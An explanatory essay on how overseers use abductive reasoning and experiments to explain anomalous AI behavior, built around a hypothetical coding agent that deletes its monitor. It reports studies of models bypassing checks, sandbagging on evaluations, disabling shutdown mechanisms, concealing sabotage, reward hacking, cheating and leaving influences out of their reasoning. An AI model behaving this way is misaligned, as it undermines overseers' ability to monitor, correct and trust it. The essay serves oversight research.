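# Abductive inference in AI oversight: how anomalous model behavior gets explained

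## What is abduction, and what counts as anomalous model behavior?

Abduction is reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor reasons this way from symptoms to a disease, as does a mechanic from a new engine noise to a fault. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) named this kind of reasoning, and philosophers of science still argue about when it justifies believing its conclusion. People who oversee AI systems rely on abduction when a model does something unexpected, because they can usually see what the model did but have to work out why.

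Suppose an operator finds that a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software on its own, has deleted the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), opens with this case and offers two explanations. The agent may have been trying to reduce the latency (delay) that the monitoring added, without understanding what the code was for, or it may have been trying to escape oversight, and the deletion would look the same in either case.

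Some of the operator's conclusions come from deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. If only a process with write permission can delete that file, and the agent deleted it, then the agent had write permission. Other conclusions come from induction, which here means reasoning from observed frequencies. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent sessions. Someone reasoning by induction would expect a similar rate in the next batch.

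Neither tells the operator why the file was deleted. Inferring "it was trying to cut the delay" from the missing file is abduction. An abductive conclusion goes beyond its premises, as an inductive one does, but its support comes from how well it would explain what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) makes the same distinction, saying that induction appeals only to frequencies, whereas abduction appeals to explanation and may also appeal to frequencies.

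New information can easily undermine an abductive conclusion, even when the beliefs behind it were true. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, you hear that two men who recently fell out have been jogging together, and you infer that they are friends again. Then you learn that they are former business partners with money matters to settle, and the inference no longer holds up. The operator's explanation can weaken in the same way. If the agent's task was to make a service faster, latency looks like a good explanation, but it looks much worse if the logs then show that the agent never timed the monitor and left slower code alone.

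### From Peirce's schema to the best explanation

In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, Peirce gave the inference a definite form:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If hypothesis A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is reason to suspect A.

The schema's conclusion has to be weak because more than one hypothesis can satisfy its premises. If C is the deletion, both the latency hypothesis and the escape hypothesis do. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives an example from eighteenth-century chemistry. A burning object goes out in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory that burning substances combine with oxygen leads us to expect this. So does the rival theory that burning substances release phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. The schema gives reason to suspect that each theory is true, even though they contradict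 each other.

The schema's purpose is also puzzling. Peirce held that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea, yet A already appears in the second line, so whoever uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Harry Frankfurt raised this objection in 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. He then considered reading the schema as a filter that selects hypotheses for testing, but rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses might account for a given fact and the filter would hardly narrow them down. *Peirce on Abduction* replies that explaining a fact satisfactorily is harder than merely entailing it, and that perhaps only a handful of hypotheses can do so. The filter reading suits oversight rather well, because an operator who suspects both latency and escape has so far decided only what to test.

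Peirce used the other two kinds of inference, deduction and induction, to test a hypothesis. Deduction derives a consequence from it. For example, if the agent deletes monitors because they are slow, it should leave a fast one alone. Induction then checks that consequence, in this case by running the agent many times with a fast monitor and counting how often it deletes the monitor.

Gilbert Harman described a stronger inference in a short paper of 1965, "The Inference to the Best Explanation". It starts from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would, and it concludes that this hypothesis is true. Harman supposed that "better" would turn on things like simplicity, plausibility, how much the hypothesis explains and how ad hoc it is, and declined to say more about them. John and Susan Josephson later wrote the inference out as premises, a form that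 Eckroth and Josephson, in *Commonsense Abductive Reasoning and Metareasoning Using Knowledge from Bayesian Networks*, adopted for a reasoning program:

- D is a collection of data.
- H would explain D, if H were true.
- No other hypothesis explains D as well.
- So H is probably true.

The third premise causes most of the difficulty. It covers every possible hypothesis, but an investigator has compared only the ones that came to mind. If the true one is missing, the winner is only the best of the false ones. Which hypotheses count as rivals is also unclear. Harman points out in *Competition for Evidential Support* that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other, and he calls the principles for telling when they compete an unsolved problem. Our agent, for example, might have removed the monitor partly because it was slow and partly because it was a monitor. *Harman and Inference to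 the Best Explanation* raises the further possibility that in typical cases nobody can eliminate all the rivals, and people make the inference anyway, without full warrant.

Many philosophers treat "abduction" and "inference to the best explanation" as synonyms, while Peirce mostly meant the invention of hypotheses by "abduction". *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection as two types of abduction and reserves Harman's phrase "inference to the best explanation" for the second. The broad usage is more convenient for oversight. Abduction then covers both proposing a hypothesis and provisionally accepting it, and inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals.

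*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social-science research for AI researchers, splits abduction into four steps: observe something unexpected, generate hypotheses, judge their plausibility, and select the best. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, 2020) adds a fifth step from Peirce's writings, to keep testing the chosen explanation because it remains tentative. Generating hypotheses and choosing among them fail in different ways. If the operator never thinks of latency as a possible cause, carefully comparing the other hypotheses won't add it to the list.

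### Bayes' rule for two explanations

None of these forms measures how far a piece of evidence should shift belief from one explanation to another. Bayes' rule does. Let $E$ be the evidence, $H_1$ the hypothesis that the agent was reducing delay, and $H_2$ the hypothesis that it was escaping oversight. Then

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

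where $P(H_1\mid E)$ means the probability of $H_1$ given $E$. The first fraction on the right compares the priors, that is, how probable each explanation was before this evidence came in. The second compares the likelihoods, how probable the evidence would be if each explanation were true. On the left are the posteriors, the probabilities of the explanations once the evidence is in. People easily confuse the last two. An agent bent on escape might very probably delete its monitor (a high likelihood), and it can still be improbable that an agent which deleted its monitor was bent on escape (a low posterior).

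If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the only possibilities, and they exclude each other, their posteriors sum to one and the rule gives each outright:

$$P(H_1\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{P(E\mid H_1)\,P(H_1)+P(E\mid H_2)\,P(H_2)}$$

With a third explanation in play, the ratio remains correct but no longer fixes either value, and both hypotheses may be improbable.

If both explanations predict the deletion about equally well, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the operator still favors whichever explanation the priors favored. To distinguish them, the operator needs evidence that only one explanation predicts, such as what the agent does with a monitor that adds no delay.

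A hypothesis can gain support from an event that it makes only slightly probable. In Dellsén's example, a geological theory implies a 0.1% chance of an earthquake in your city next week, and every rival theory implies a chance of less than 0.00001%. If the earthquake happens, it strongly supports the first theory over its rivals, even though that theory made an earthquake unlikely. Language models normally sample their outputs, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. Peirce's requirement that a hypothesis make the surprising fact "a matter of course" is therefore too strict here. A good explanation of something an agent does in one run out of fifty only needs to make it more probable than the rival explanations do.

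Philosophers disagree about how inference to the best explanation relates to this arithmetic. Dellsén favors a hybrid view, on which imperfect reasoners can approximate the probabilities they cannot fully work out by comparing and accepting explanations. Most overseers fit this description, since they seldom have defensible numbers to put into the formula.

### When behavior is anomalous

In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Peirce explained that surprise arises from the expectations our existing knowledge gives us. A phenomenon that meets these expectations strengthens the habit of thought behind them but teaches us nothing new. When a phenomenon breaks them, we want an idea that would connect it with earlier experience, and abduction is the process of setting up that idea as a hypothesis.

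In AI oversight, an anomaly is model behavior that departs from what its overseers expected and calls for an explanation. What counts as an anomaly therefore depends on the observer. An engineer who had told the agent to strip out everything slow might not find the deletion odd, but the security team would. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked several models to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files revealed that its main client, based in Myanmar, used the product for mass surveillance. Kimi K2.5 warned investors in 65% of runs, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did. An overseer who had worked with only one of these models would find the other's behavior anomalous.

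Surprise is also a poor guide to harm. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* advises researchers to study behavior that known training tendencies do not easily predict, because otherwise the explanation "it was trained to act this way" is hard to rule out and leaves little to explain. This is sensible advice for choosing a research problem, but an overseer cannot ignore a harmful action just because training made it predictable.

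Eckroth and Josephson use "anomaly" more narrowly, for a report that their program still cannot explain after a first attempt. The program then checks whether the plausibility threshold excluded the right explanation, whether an explanation accepted earlier is blocking it, or whether there is too little evidence to decide. It dismisses the report as noise only if none of these checks helps. Overseers can also dismiss a report as noise, since logs contain errors and monitors raise false alarms, but it seems right to try this last.

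### Mistake or misalignment

The right fix depends on the cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes its central distinction, between mistakes and misalignment, from that paper. A mistake is a harmful action that the model didn't realize was harmful, while misalignment is a harmful action that the model knew violated what its user or developer wanted. The post suggests that if the agent was merely confused about the monitoring code, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the agent meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter, and the developer would need sturdier and more expensive defenses.

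The simple fix does sometimes work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation in which models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the behavior disappeared once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the math.

The two explanations of the deleted monitor do not exactly match these two categories. An agent that removed the monitor to save time, knowing that the operator wanted it kept, would count as misaligned even if it had no aim of escaping. Investigators therefore need to find out both what drove the action and whether the model knew it was unwelcome. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating such cases, encountered this problem with the model Kimi K2 Thinking, which took shortcuts in its work. The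 experiments supported a real disposition toward less effortful actions. The researchers found no good evidence that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but because of confounds they could not confidently rule this out. The SWE-chat figure of 1.9% has the same limitation. Despite the title of the post it comes from, the figure is based on what the agent did without permission, so it may well include mistakes.

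It is also unclear whether a language model "knows" or "wants" anything in the ordinary sense. One circuit might drive an action while another represents a negative judgment of it. The post's working definition of a motivation is any simple, easily described factor that helps explain a model's behavior across a variety of contexts. This makes claims about motives testable, but it gives little help with a single strange act in a single setting.

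The post lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have benign explanations and says this has largely been the pattern when researchers investigated further. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a more mixed result when it varied the situations that models faced. Strategic factors influenced the models' behavior about as much as non-strategic ones, such as clarified instructions, which the institute takes as support for the view that earlier one-off incidents partly reflected genuine misalignment. I would not rely heavily on the ten benign cases as a prior for new ones, because a capable model trying to evade oversight would tend to act where an innocent explanation was available.

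### The evidence an overseer has

The basic record is the transcript, which contains the messages, the commands the agent issued, and their output. In the case of the deleted monitor, the transcript would show whether the agent had timed the code before deleting the monitor. To rerun the incident, an investigator also needs a snapshot of the files, and even that may not be enough if the agent was interacting with live outside services.

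Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. It is often the quickest source of candidate explanations. For example, a remark about slow response times would immediately suggest latency as a possible cause. It is weaker as proof, because the plain meaning of the text may not capture everything the text contributes to the model's reasoning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a failure in which rewording the text breaks the model's reasoning, even though the meaning is preserved.

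An overseer can ask the model follow-up questions, but asking directly why it did something may not produce a useful answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviors. These models do not confess when an auditor asks them directly. Indirect questions can be more informative. Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes avoided fixing a batch of coding errors that it needed to fix. When investigators described the situation in the third person and asked what to do, it never advised leaving the errors alone, which counts against the idea that it had misunderstood the task.

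Resampling means rerunning a model many times from the same point to measure how often a behavior occurs. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought is inadequate for understanding causes, because a model defines a distribution over many possible chains. The paper measures how much a part of the reasoning matters by keeping it fixed and regenerating what follows. In scenarios where models blackmailed people, sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

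A counterfactual edit is a change an investigator makes to the prompt or environment to see whether the behavior also changes. In the UK AISI's example, if an AI deletes important messages less often after learning that humans are monitoring it, then being watched probably affects its decisions. In the fundraising experiment, Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, and Kimi K2.5's warnings fell from 65% of runs to none. Removing only the ethically charged content reduced them to 35%. It is hard to know exactly what such an edit has changed, because altering one detail can shift others.

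Activation-reading tools turn a model's internal numerical states into labels or sentences. A sparse autoencoder breaks those states into many features, which researchers label. A natural language autoencoder produces a description in ordinary prose, and an activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's internal states. Researchers use these tools because they may reveal something that behavior does not show. For example, *Alignment fine-tuning induces conditional misalignment* set out to use natural language autoencoders on a model that misbehaves only under certain conditions, to see whether the problem was visible inside it when those conditions were absent.

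Investigator agents are AI systems that examine another model's behavior and propose or test explanations of it. In a pipeline from Anthropic, a screening stage finds an odd behavior and turns it into a question. An investigator agent then tests edits to the prompt, measuring each over 30 responses. The pipeline then produces an explanation that summarizes these experiments. Because the true cause is usually unknown, Anthropic judges these explanations by how well they help predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

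## Is investigating an anomaly an inference to the best explanation?

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper by a group of safety researchers, describes a procedure for finding out why a model did something alarming. The researchers first called the procedure "model incrimination" and now call it "model forensics", which fits better because an investigation may clear the model. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought for hypotheses about what drove the behavior. They then test those hypotheses, mainly by changing the prompt or the environment and running the model again. Nobody can check the true reason directly, so the researchers accept an explanation when independent experiments support it.

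They practiced on six environments, simulated tasks in which a model acts as an agent and does something concerning. In one, the model has to commit a small change to a code library, but a checking tool blocks the commit because the library is full of old errors. Kimi K2 Thinking got around the check in 13% of runs. In another, documentation warns of consequences for the model's deployment if it scores too well on a math test, and DeepSeek R1 often took the warning as an instruction to underperform. They also investigated reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's author did not intend, and concluded that frontier models do this strategically and weaker models do not. In related work, Aditya and Gerson built the fundraising task described earlier. They also built an evaluation that an earlier copy of the model had apparently sabotaged, to see whether the model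 would report the sabotage.

According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a good practice environment has a prompt that does not nudge the model toward the bad act, a user whose wishes are clear, and a legitimate way for the model to do the task. Each requirement removes a rival explanation before the investigation starts. If nothing in the prompt suggested the shortcut, investigators can rule out that the model was following the prompt. Real incidents lack this preparation, so whoever investigates the deleted monitor may have to begin by asking whether a badly worded instruction caused the deletion.

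The procedure follows Peirce's sequence closely. The surprising fact is the forced commit or the deleted monitor. Reading the chain of thought supplies hypotheses that would make this fact unsurprising. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking's chain of thought included the remark that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which suggested that the model was avoiding effort. Deduction then yields the prediction that such a model should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors. Induction tests the prediction by counting how often the model takes the shortcut. Accepting the hypothesis once several experiments agree looks like inference to the best explanation, but whether it is depends on how the later steps work. Hypothesis testing, Bayesian updating and causal inference can each describe those steps without appealing to explanation.

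### Hypothesis testing

Peirce supports the view that abduction ends once experiments begin, since he left testing to deduction and induction. The hypothetico-deductive model, which Dellsén associates with William Whewell, Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel, also sharply separates proposing a hypothesis from testing it. A hypothesis starts as a guess, and Hempel thought that no rules could govern the guessing. It gains support when observable consequences deduced from it turn out to be correct. On this view, the latency hypothesis can gain support only from the test with the fast monitor, whether the operator got it from the chain of thought or simply guessed it.

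Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, gives a reason to set aside explanatory appeal when testing a hypothesis. If a hypothesis would explain the facts well, that is a reason to pursue it, but not to accept it. He draws an analogy with a forecasting rule that would be very valuable if it were accurate. Its value is a reason to check the rule, but not evidence that the rule is accurate.

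But investigators can't choose between hypotheses by checking consequences that the hypotheses share. Dellsén points out that if a theory implies the evidence, so does the same theory with any other claim added. Suppose the agent leaves fast monitors alone, as the latency hypothesis predicts. This fits equally well with the hypothesis that the agent was cutting latency and also plans to escape next year. Investigators would drop the added claim because it explains nothing, which is a judgment about explanation. A Bayesian could reply that the longer hypothesis is less probable.

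Failed predictions leave more room for abduction. If Kimi K2 Thinking knew that its shortcuts were unwelcome, we would expect it to try to hide them. Researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, but never saw it favor the narrow review after taking a shortcut. It may have thought it had done nothing wrong, or it may have suspected a test, misunderstood the options or been unwilling to cover anything up. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends changing one's mind very little after a failed prediction, unless there is strong reason to think the experiment would have detected the effect. The investigator therefore has to decide whether a false hypothesis or a bad test better explains the result.

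*Inferring and Explaining* describes experiments as a systematic way of gathering new data, after which the investigator reassesses how well each rival explanation accounts for the data. So abduction can continue through the experimental stage, even though deriving a prediction and counting outcomes are not themselves abductive.

### Bayesian updating

Suppose the operator gives the latency hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the escape hypothesis 0.2, and rules out everything else. The operator then runs the agent once with a monitor that adds no delay. An agent that was cutting latency would delete this monitor in 5% of runs, and one that was escaping oversight would delete it in 60%. The agent deletes it. The odds of latency against escape become

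$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.05}{0.60}=\frac{1}{3}$$

so latency falls to 0.25 and escape rises to 0.75. No term in the calculation stands for the quality of an explanation. If a good explanation makes the evidence more probable, the likelihood already reflects this, and a bonus for explaining well would count the same merit twice. Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, sides with a 2013 paper by William Roche and Elliott Sober whose title calls explanatoriness "evidentially irrelevant".

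Probability also explains why the forensics researchers want independent experiments. Suppose each of three experiments would favor latency one time in four even if latency were false. If their errors are independent, all three will mislead only one time in 64. If they share a flaw, such as the model recognizing each one as a test, the chance could be as high as one in four.

A defender of explanation can ask where the 5% and the 60% came from. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes the most likely explanation from the "loveliest", which would give the most understanding if it were true. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely correct but tells us almost nothing. The same is true of saying that the agent deleted the monitor because it was disposed to delete monitors.

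Lipton argues that "best" has to mean loveliest. Advice to infer the likeliest explanation would be unhelpful, because we want to know how to tell which explanation is likeliest. He proposes that scientists use loveliness as a guide, judging a hypothesis more probable when it has wide scope, makes precise predictions, specifies a mechanism or simplifies the overall picture. The operator does something similar when estimating how often a latency-cutting agent would delete a fast monitor. The operator can't look that number up, so they estimate it by thinking through how the supposed motive would work.

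This reply fits Dellsén's preferred hybrid view, which combines the other two kinds of account in the survey. On inferential accounts, an investigator accepts the hypothesis that explains best, while on probabilistic accounts the investigator only adjusts probabilities. Dellsén adds that the requirements depend on the conclusion. Deciding which hypothesis to investigate next requires little, but reaching high confidence requires a long process that may never succeed.

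However, loveliness may be a poor guide to language models. A secret wish to escape would explain many odd actions at once through a mechanism familiar from human life, but the ten alarming behaviors mentioned earlier had more mundane causes. Norton complains that philosophers too often illustrate inference to the best explanation with examples of human action, such as bootprints in fresh snow, where the right explanation is obvious and has no serious rival. Fluent first-person reasoning can make a model's behavior look like one of these easy cases. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that expectations based on humans may not transfer to models. Loveliness can help an operator guess at a likelihood, but the operator should replace the guess with a measured rate as soon as one is available.

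### Causal inference by intervention

In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis worked in a Vienna maternity hospital where far more women died of childbed fever in one division than in the other. He removed one difference after another. Changing the position in which women gave birth, for example, had no effect. Then he realized that doctors and students in the worse division were coming to deliveries straight from autopsies. He had them disinfect their hands, and the excess deaths stopped.

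Lipton presents Semmelweis's investigation of childbed fever as inference to the best explanation, guided by a contrastive question: why did women in one ward fall ill rather than women in the other? On Norton's reading, Semmelweis used only John Stuart Mill's method of difference and could have stated his whole argument without mentioning explanation. Under that method, if an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the cases differ in a single circumstance, that circumstance is the cause.

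Counterfactual edits often have the same form. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents take shortcuts that would help them finish a task, includes two variants in which the agent has permission to take an action that is useful in only one of them. Because permission stays fixed, comparing how often agents take the action in each variant can show whether usefulness matters.

Woodward's theory of explanation suits such experiments. For him, explaining an outcome means finding the factors it depends on and saying how it would change if they were different. He rejects inference to the best explanation in favor of "inference to the only explanation". An investigator lists the potential explanations, uses evidence to rule out all but one, and accepts the one that remains, regardless of how satisfying it is.

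Norton goes further and argues that the general account of inference to the best explanation is of little use anywhere. In the scientific cases he examines, the favored hypothesis beats its rivals for ordinary reasons. Either the evidence contradicts a rival, or the rival needs extra assumptions that no evidence supports, which he calls "evidential debt". Scientists then go from preferring the hypothesis to committing to it, usually because they presume they haven't overlooked a better one.

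His terms apply well to forensics. Someone who says that the agent spared the fast monitor only because it recognized a test has taken on evidential debt, and should look for signs that it did recognize one. Aditya and Gerson ran a similar check in the fundraising task and found that Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a possible test.

Even so, an experiment can need more interpretation than the method of difference provides. *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a book chapter on how scientists interpret controlled experiments, argues that some of these experiments do not fit the method. One of its main examples comes from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who found that the initial electric current in a nerve fiber flowed inward in seawater but outward in a medium without sodium. They knew how the two conditions differed because they had set them up,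 but they still had to work out what was happening in the fiber. The chapter treats that reasoning as abduction. An investigator who removes the delay and sees the deletions stop is in a similar position. The edit shows that the delay mattered, but "the agent was trying to save time" is a further claim about what in the agent responded to the delay.

### What an edit leaves open

An edit may change something besides the factor it targets, or remove that factor only partly. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance of people with the surveillance of vehicles to remove the model's ethical concerns, ethical reasons still appeared in 26% of its justifications, down from 84%. An edit may also seem to do nothing because another factor is enough to produce the behavior. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference on its own, but once Aditya and Gerson had removed the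 model's other main reasons for warning investors, the move cut the warnings from 19% of runs to 3%.

Beliefs are especially hard to isolate. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. This claim is reassuring only because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed the permission if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. To test that, an investigator would have to change the model's view of the bypass and nothing else. In our case, adding "Monitoring code is essential" to the agent's instructions might change what the agent believes about the monitor, but it would also draw attention to the monitor and hint at what the operator wants.

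A clean edit can still leave the cause open to several descriptions. In the sabotaged evaluation, DeepSeek R1 concealed the sabotage in 46.9% of runs when an earlier copy of itself was responsible, and in 7.4% when a whistleblowing developer was. It might have wanted to be consistent with its earlier self, or it might have trusted its own notes more. Both explanations fit this result, so the researchers checked how often the model expressed doubt about the note in its reasoning. The rates were similar in the two conditions, which was evidence against the explanation that it trusted its own notes more.

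The right description also depends on the contrast an overseer has in mind. Latency may explain why the agent deleted the monitor rather than leaving it in place, but not why it deleted the monitor rather than asking first. The second contrast matters more for deciding whether the agent knew the deletion was unwelcome.

Suppose now that the investigator can do reruns, and that the agent deletes the slow monitor in 50 of 100 runs and a fast one in 20 of 100. If these rates are accurate, at most 20 of the 50 deletions would have happened without the delay, so the delay made the difference in at least 30. The investigator can't tell from these counts whether it made the difference in the original deletion. To explain that deletion, the investigator has to search the original transcript for details that one explanation accounts for better than the other, such as whether the agent had timed the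 monitor before deleting it.

Where live outside services make a rerun impossible, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using language models to simulate their replies. The experiment then tests a reconstruction, and its result applies to the incident only if the reconstruction preserves whatever mattered to the model's behavior. The conclusion is weaker but still has value. Woodward's examples of elimination include the argument that an asteroid impact caused a mass extinction, which nobody could rerun. Investigators who can't rerun an incident depend on the traces it left, and they may have to stop with two explanations that they haven't ruled out.

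### Motives as causes and as predictors

"Trying to save time" could refer to a state inside the agent that causes the deletion. It could also be a summary that predicts what the agent does, regardless of what happens inside it. The forensics researchers mostly adopt the predictive view and compare it to the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behavior.

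The choice affects what "best explanation" means. If motives are inner causes, an investigator who prefers a simple motive is assuming that the model's workings are simple, and needs a reason to assume this. If a motive is by definition a simple factor that accounts for behavior across many contexts, then simplicity and scope are part of what makes a claim about motives correct, so Lipton's gap between lovely and likely explanations becomes much narrower. Karvonen and colleagues apply a similar standard in the Anthropic pipeline described earlier, treating the measured effects of prompt edits as ground truth and the written explanations only as proposals.

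Overseers still have reason to care about more than the behavior seen so far. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a test with two records of an agent sending money to an address one letter away from a friend's. In one, the agent had a second, harmful task of sending money there. In the other, it made an ordinary payment to the friend, and researchers then replaced the right address with the wrong one throughout the record. The payments look the same, but a good forensic report should incriminate only the first agent. The predictive view can accommodate this, because the two agents would presumably react differently if someone pointed out the misspelling. On that view, a motive claim also covers untested situations, and could be wrong about them.

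A reader's comment on Aditya and Gerson's post proposes that investigators stop asking what a model wants, since the question may have no determinate answer, and ask instead which pattern of reasoning an environment activated and how robust that pattern is to changes. These questions are easier to test, and the answers may be enough to choose a fix, but they don't settle whether the model knew its action was unwelcome.

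### Which steps are abductive

Reading a model's chain of thought to come up with hypotheses is abduction in Peirce's sense. None of the rival descriptions replaces this step, because Bayes' rule needs hypotheses to compare and the method of difference needs factors to vary. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that even a chain of thought that let investigators answer every yes-or-no question would not be enough, because they also need it to find the right questions.

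The middle of the procedure involves little abduction. Deriving a prediction is deduction, and measuring how an edit changes the rate of a behavior is causal inference from frequencies. How much abduction is needed to interpret the measurement depends on the experiment. A clean edit with a large effect leaves little to interpret, but a failed prediction gives the investigator a new anomaly to explain.

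Accepting a motive at the end of an investigation is usually inference to the best explanation. Woodward's stronger inference requires a complete list of potential explanations, and investigators can rarely claim to have one for a language model, whose reasons may not readily occur to people. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results when the ones it received contained planted, false and defamatory material about Anthropic. It had mistaken the situation for a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and it had been trained to ignore such attacks. Norton's warning about moving from preferring an explanation to committing to it therefore applies. An operator who prefers the latency explanation after several independent experiments can reasonably use it to choose a fix, but should keep watching for deletions that latency would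 not explain.

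## Where do the candidate explanations come from?

An investigator can only test an explanation that someone has thought of. For the deleted monitor, latency and escape come to mind easily because engineers worry about slow code and safety researchers about escape, but the true explanation may be neither. Investigators look for other candidates in the model's reasoning, its answers to questions, its training, and records of earlier incidents. They can also get candidates from activation-reading tools and investigator agents.

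### The chain of thought

Most investigations start with the chain of thought because it can show how the model interpreted its situation. In the fundraising task, Aditya and Gerson listed possible motives after reading Kimi K2.5's reasoning. These included ethical duty, legal duty, protecting investors and protecting the company. They also listed working in an automated process that people seldom checked, which the model often mentioned but an outsider might easily have missed. When the researchers removed the sentence about automation, warnings fell from 65% of runs to 51%. Protecting the company mattered little, since the rate was still 64% when they told the model that disclosure would cause the company significant damage.

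A false lead like this wastes an experiment, but an omission can be worse, because researchers may never think to test the missing factor. To measure omissions, researchers plant a cue, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to the review of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

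*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in only about 33%. Neither mentioned it in 11.8%. These figures look far better than Chen's, but they are based on keyword matches, and a response can mention a hint without acknowledging that the model relied on it.

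Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, set a stricter standard. They gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as the user's politics, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Their main measure is

$$\text{UAR}=\text{CFR}\times(1-\text{VCR})$$

where CFR is the share of answers that follow the cue, VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision, and UAR is the share that follow the cue without stating it. If half of all answers follow the cue and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, UAR is 20%.

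On all 15 models, UAR was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. This makes incidents harder to investigate, because agents get much of their information from tools. If our agent learned from a log file that the monitor was slow, its reasoning might never mention the delay.

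Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models began omitting more of what they took from the user's message.

Models also leave some influences out of their reasoning more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models in every family it tested disclosed social-pressure hints less often than rule-breaking hints. An investigator therefore shouldn't rule out pleasing the user as a motive just because the reasoning never mentions it.

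The problem also occurs without artificially planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, though at fairly low rates. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their pipeline on reasoning models, they found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought.

Researchers disagree about what omissions from a chain of thought prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint is not necessarily unfaithful, because a model's computation may not fit into a step-by-step narrative. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for difficult work. METR asks whether the text contains enough information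 for monitoring, even if it leaves some out.

A chain of thought can be incomplete, or even self-serving, and still suggest a hypothesis that leads to the right experiment. It can also contain clues that the model never gives as reasons for its behavior. Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2 Thinking a number-guessing game in which it could find the answer by opening a file, and it cheated in 76.8% of runs. They compared many transcripts and noticed that runs that began with thoughts about the rules and grading tended to end in cheating, while runs that went straight to the mathematics did not. They then restarted the model from two different opening paragraphs, and it cheated in 65.3% of runs from one and 37.7% from the other.

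A misleading trace can still suggest an explanation, depending on its form. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that overrode a source text they were supposed to stay faithful to. In 65.1% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then gave an unfaithful answer. In GPT-4o's most common failure, the reasoning covered the document's structure and didn't mention the override. The paper considers Claude's pattern dangerous because the reasoning would look responsible to a monitor that hasn't seen the original instruction. But an investigator who has the instruction can get a candidate explanation from Claude's reasoning, which GPT-4o's doesn't provide.

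### Questions put to the model

A model's answers can suggest candidate explanations, but they are a poor guide to which ones matter. When Aditya and Gerson required Kimi K2.5 to justify its edits to the fundraising email, it cited investor protection in 100% of the runs where it gave a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content reduced warnings about three times as much as any other single change.

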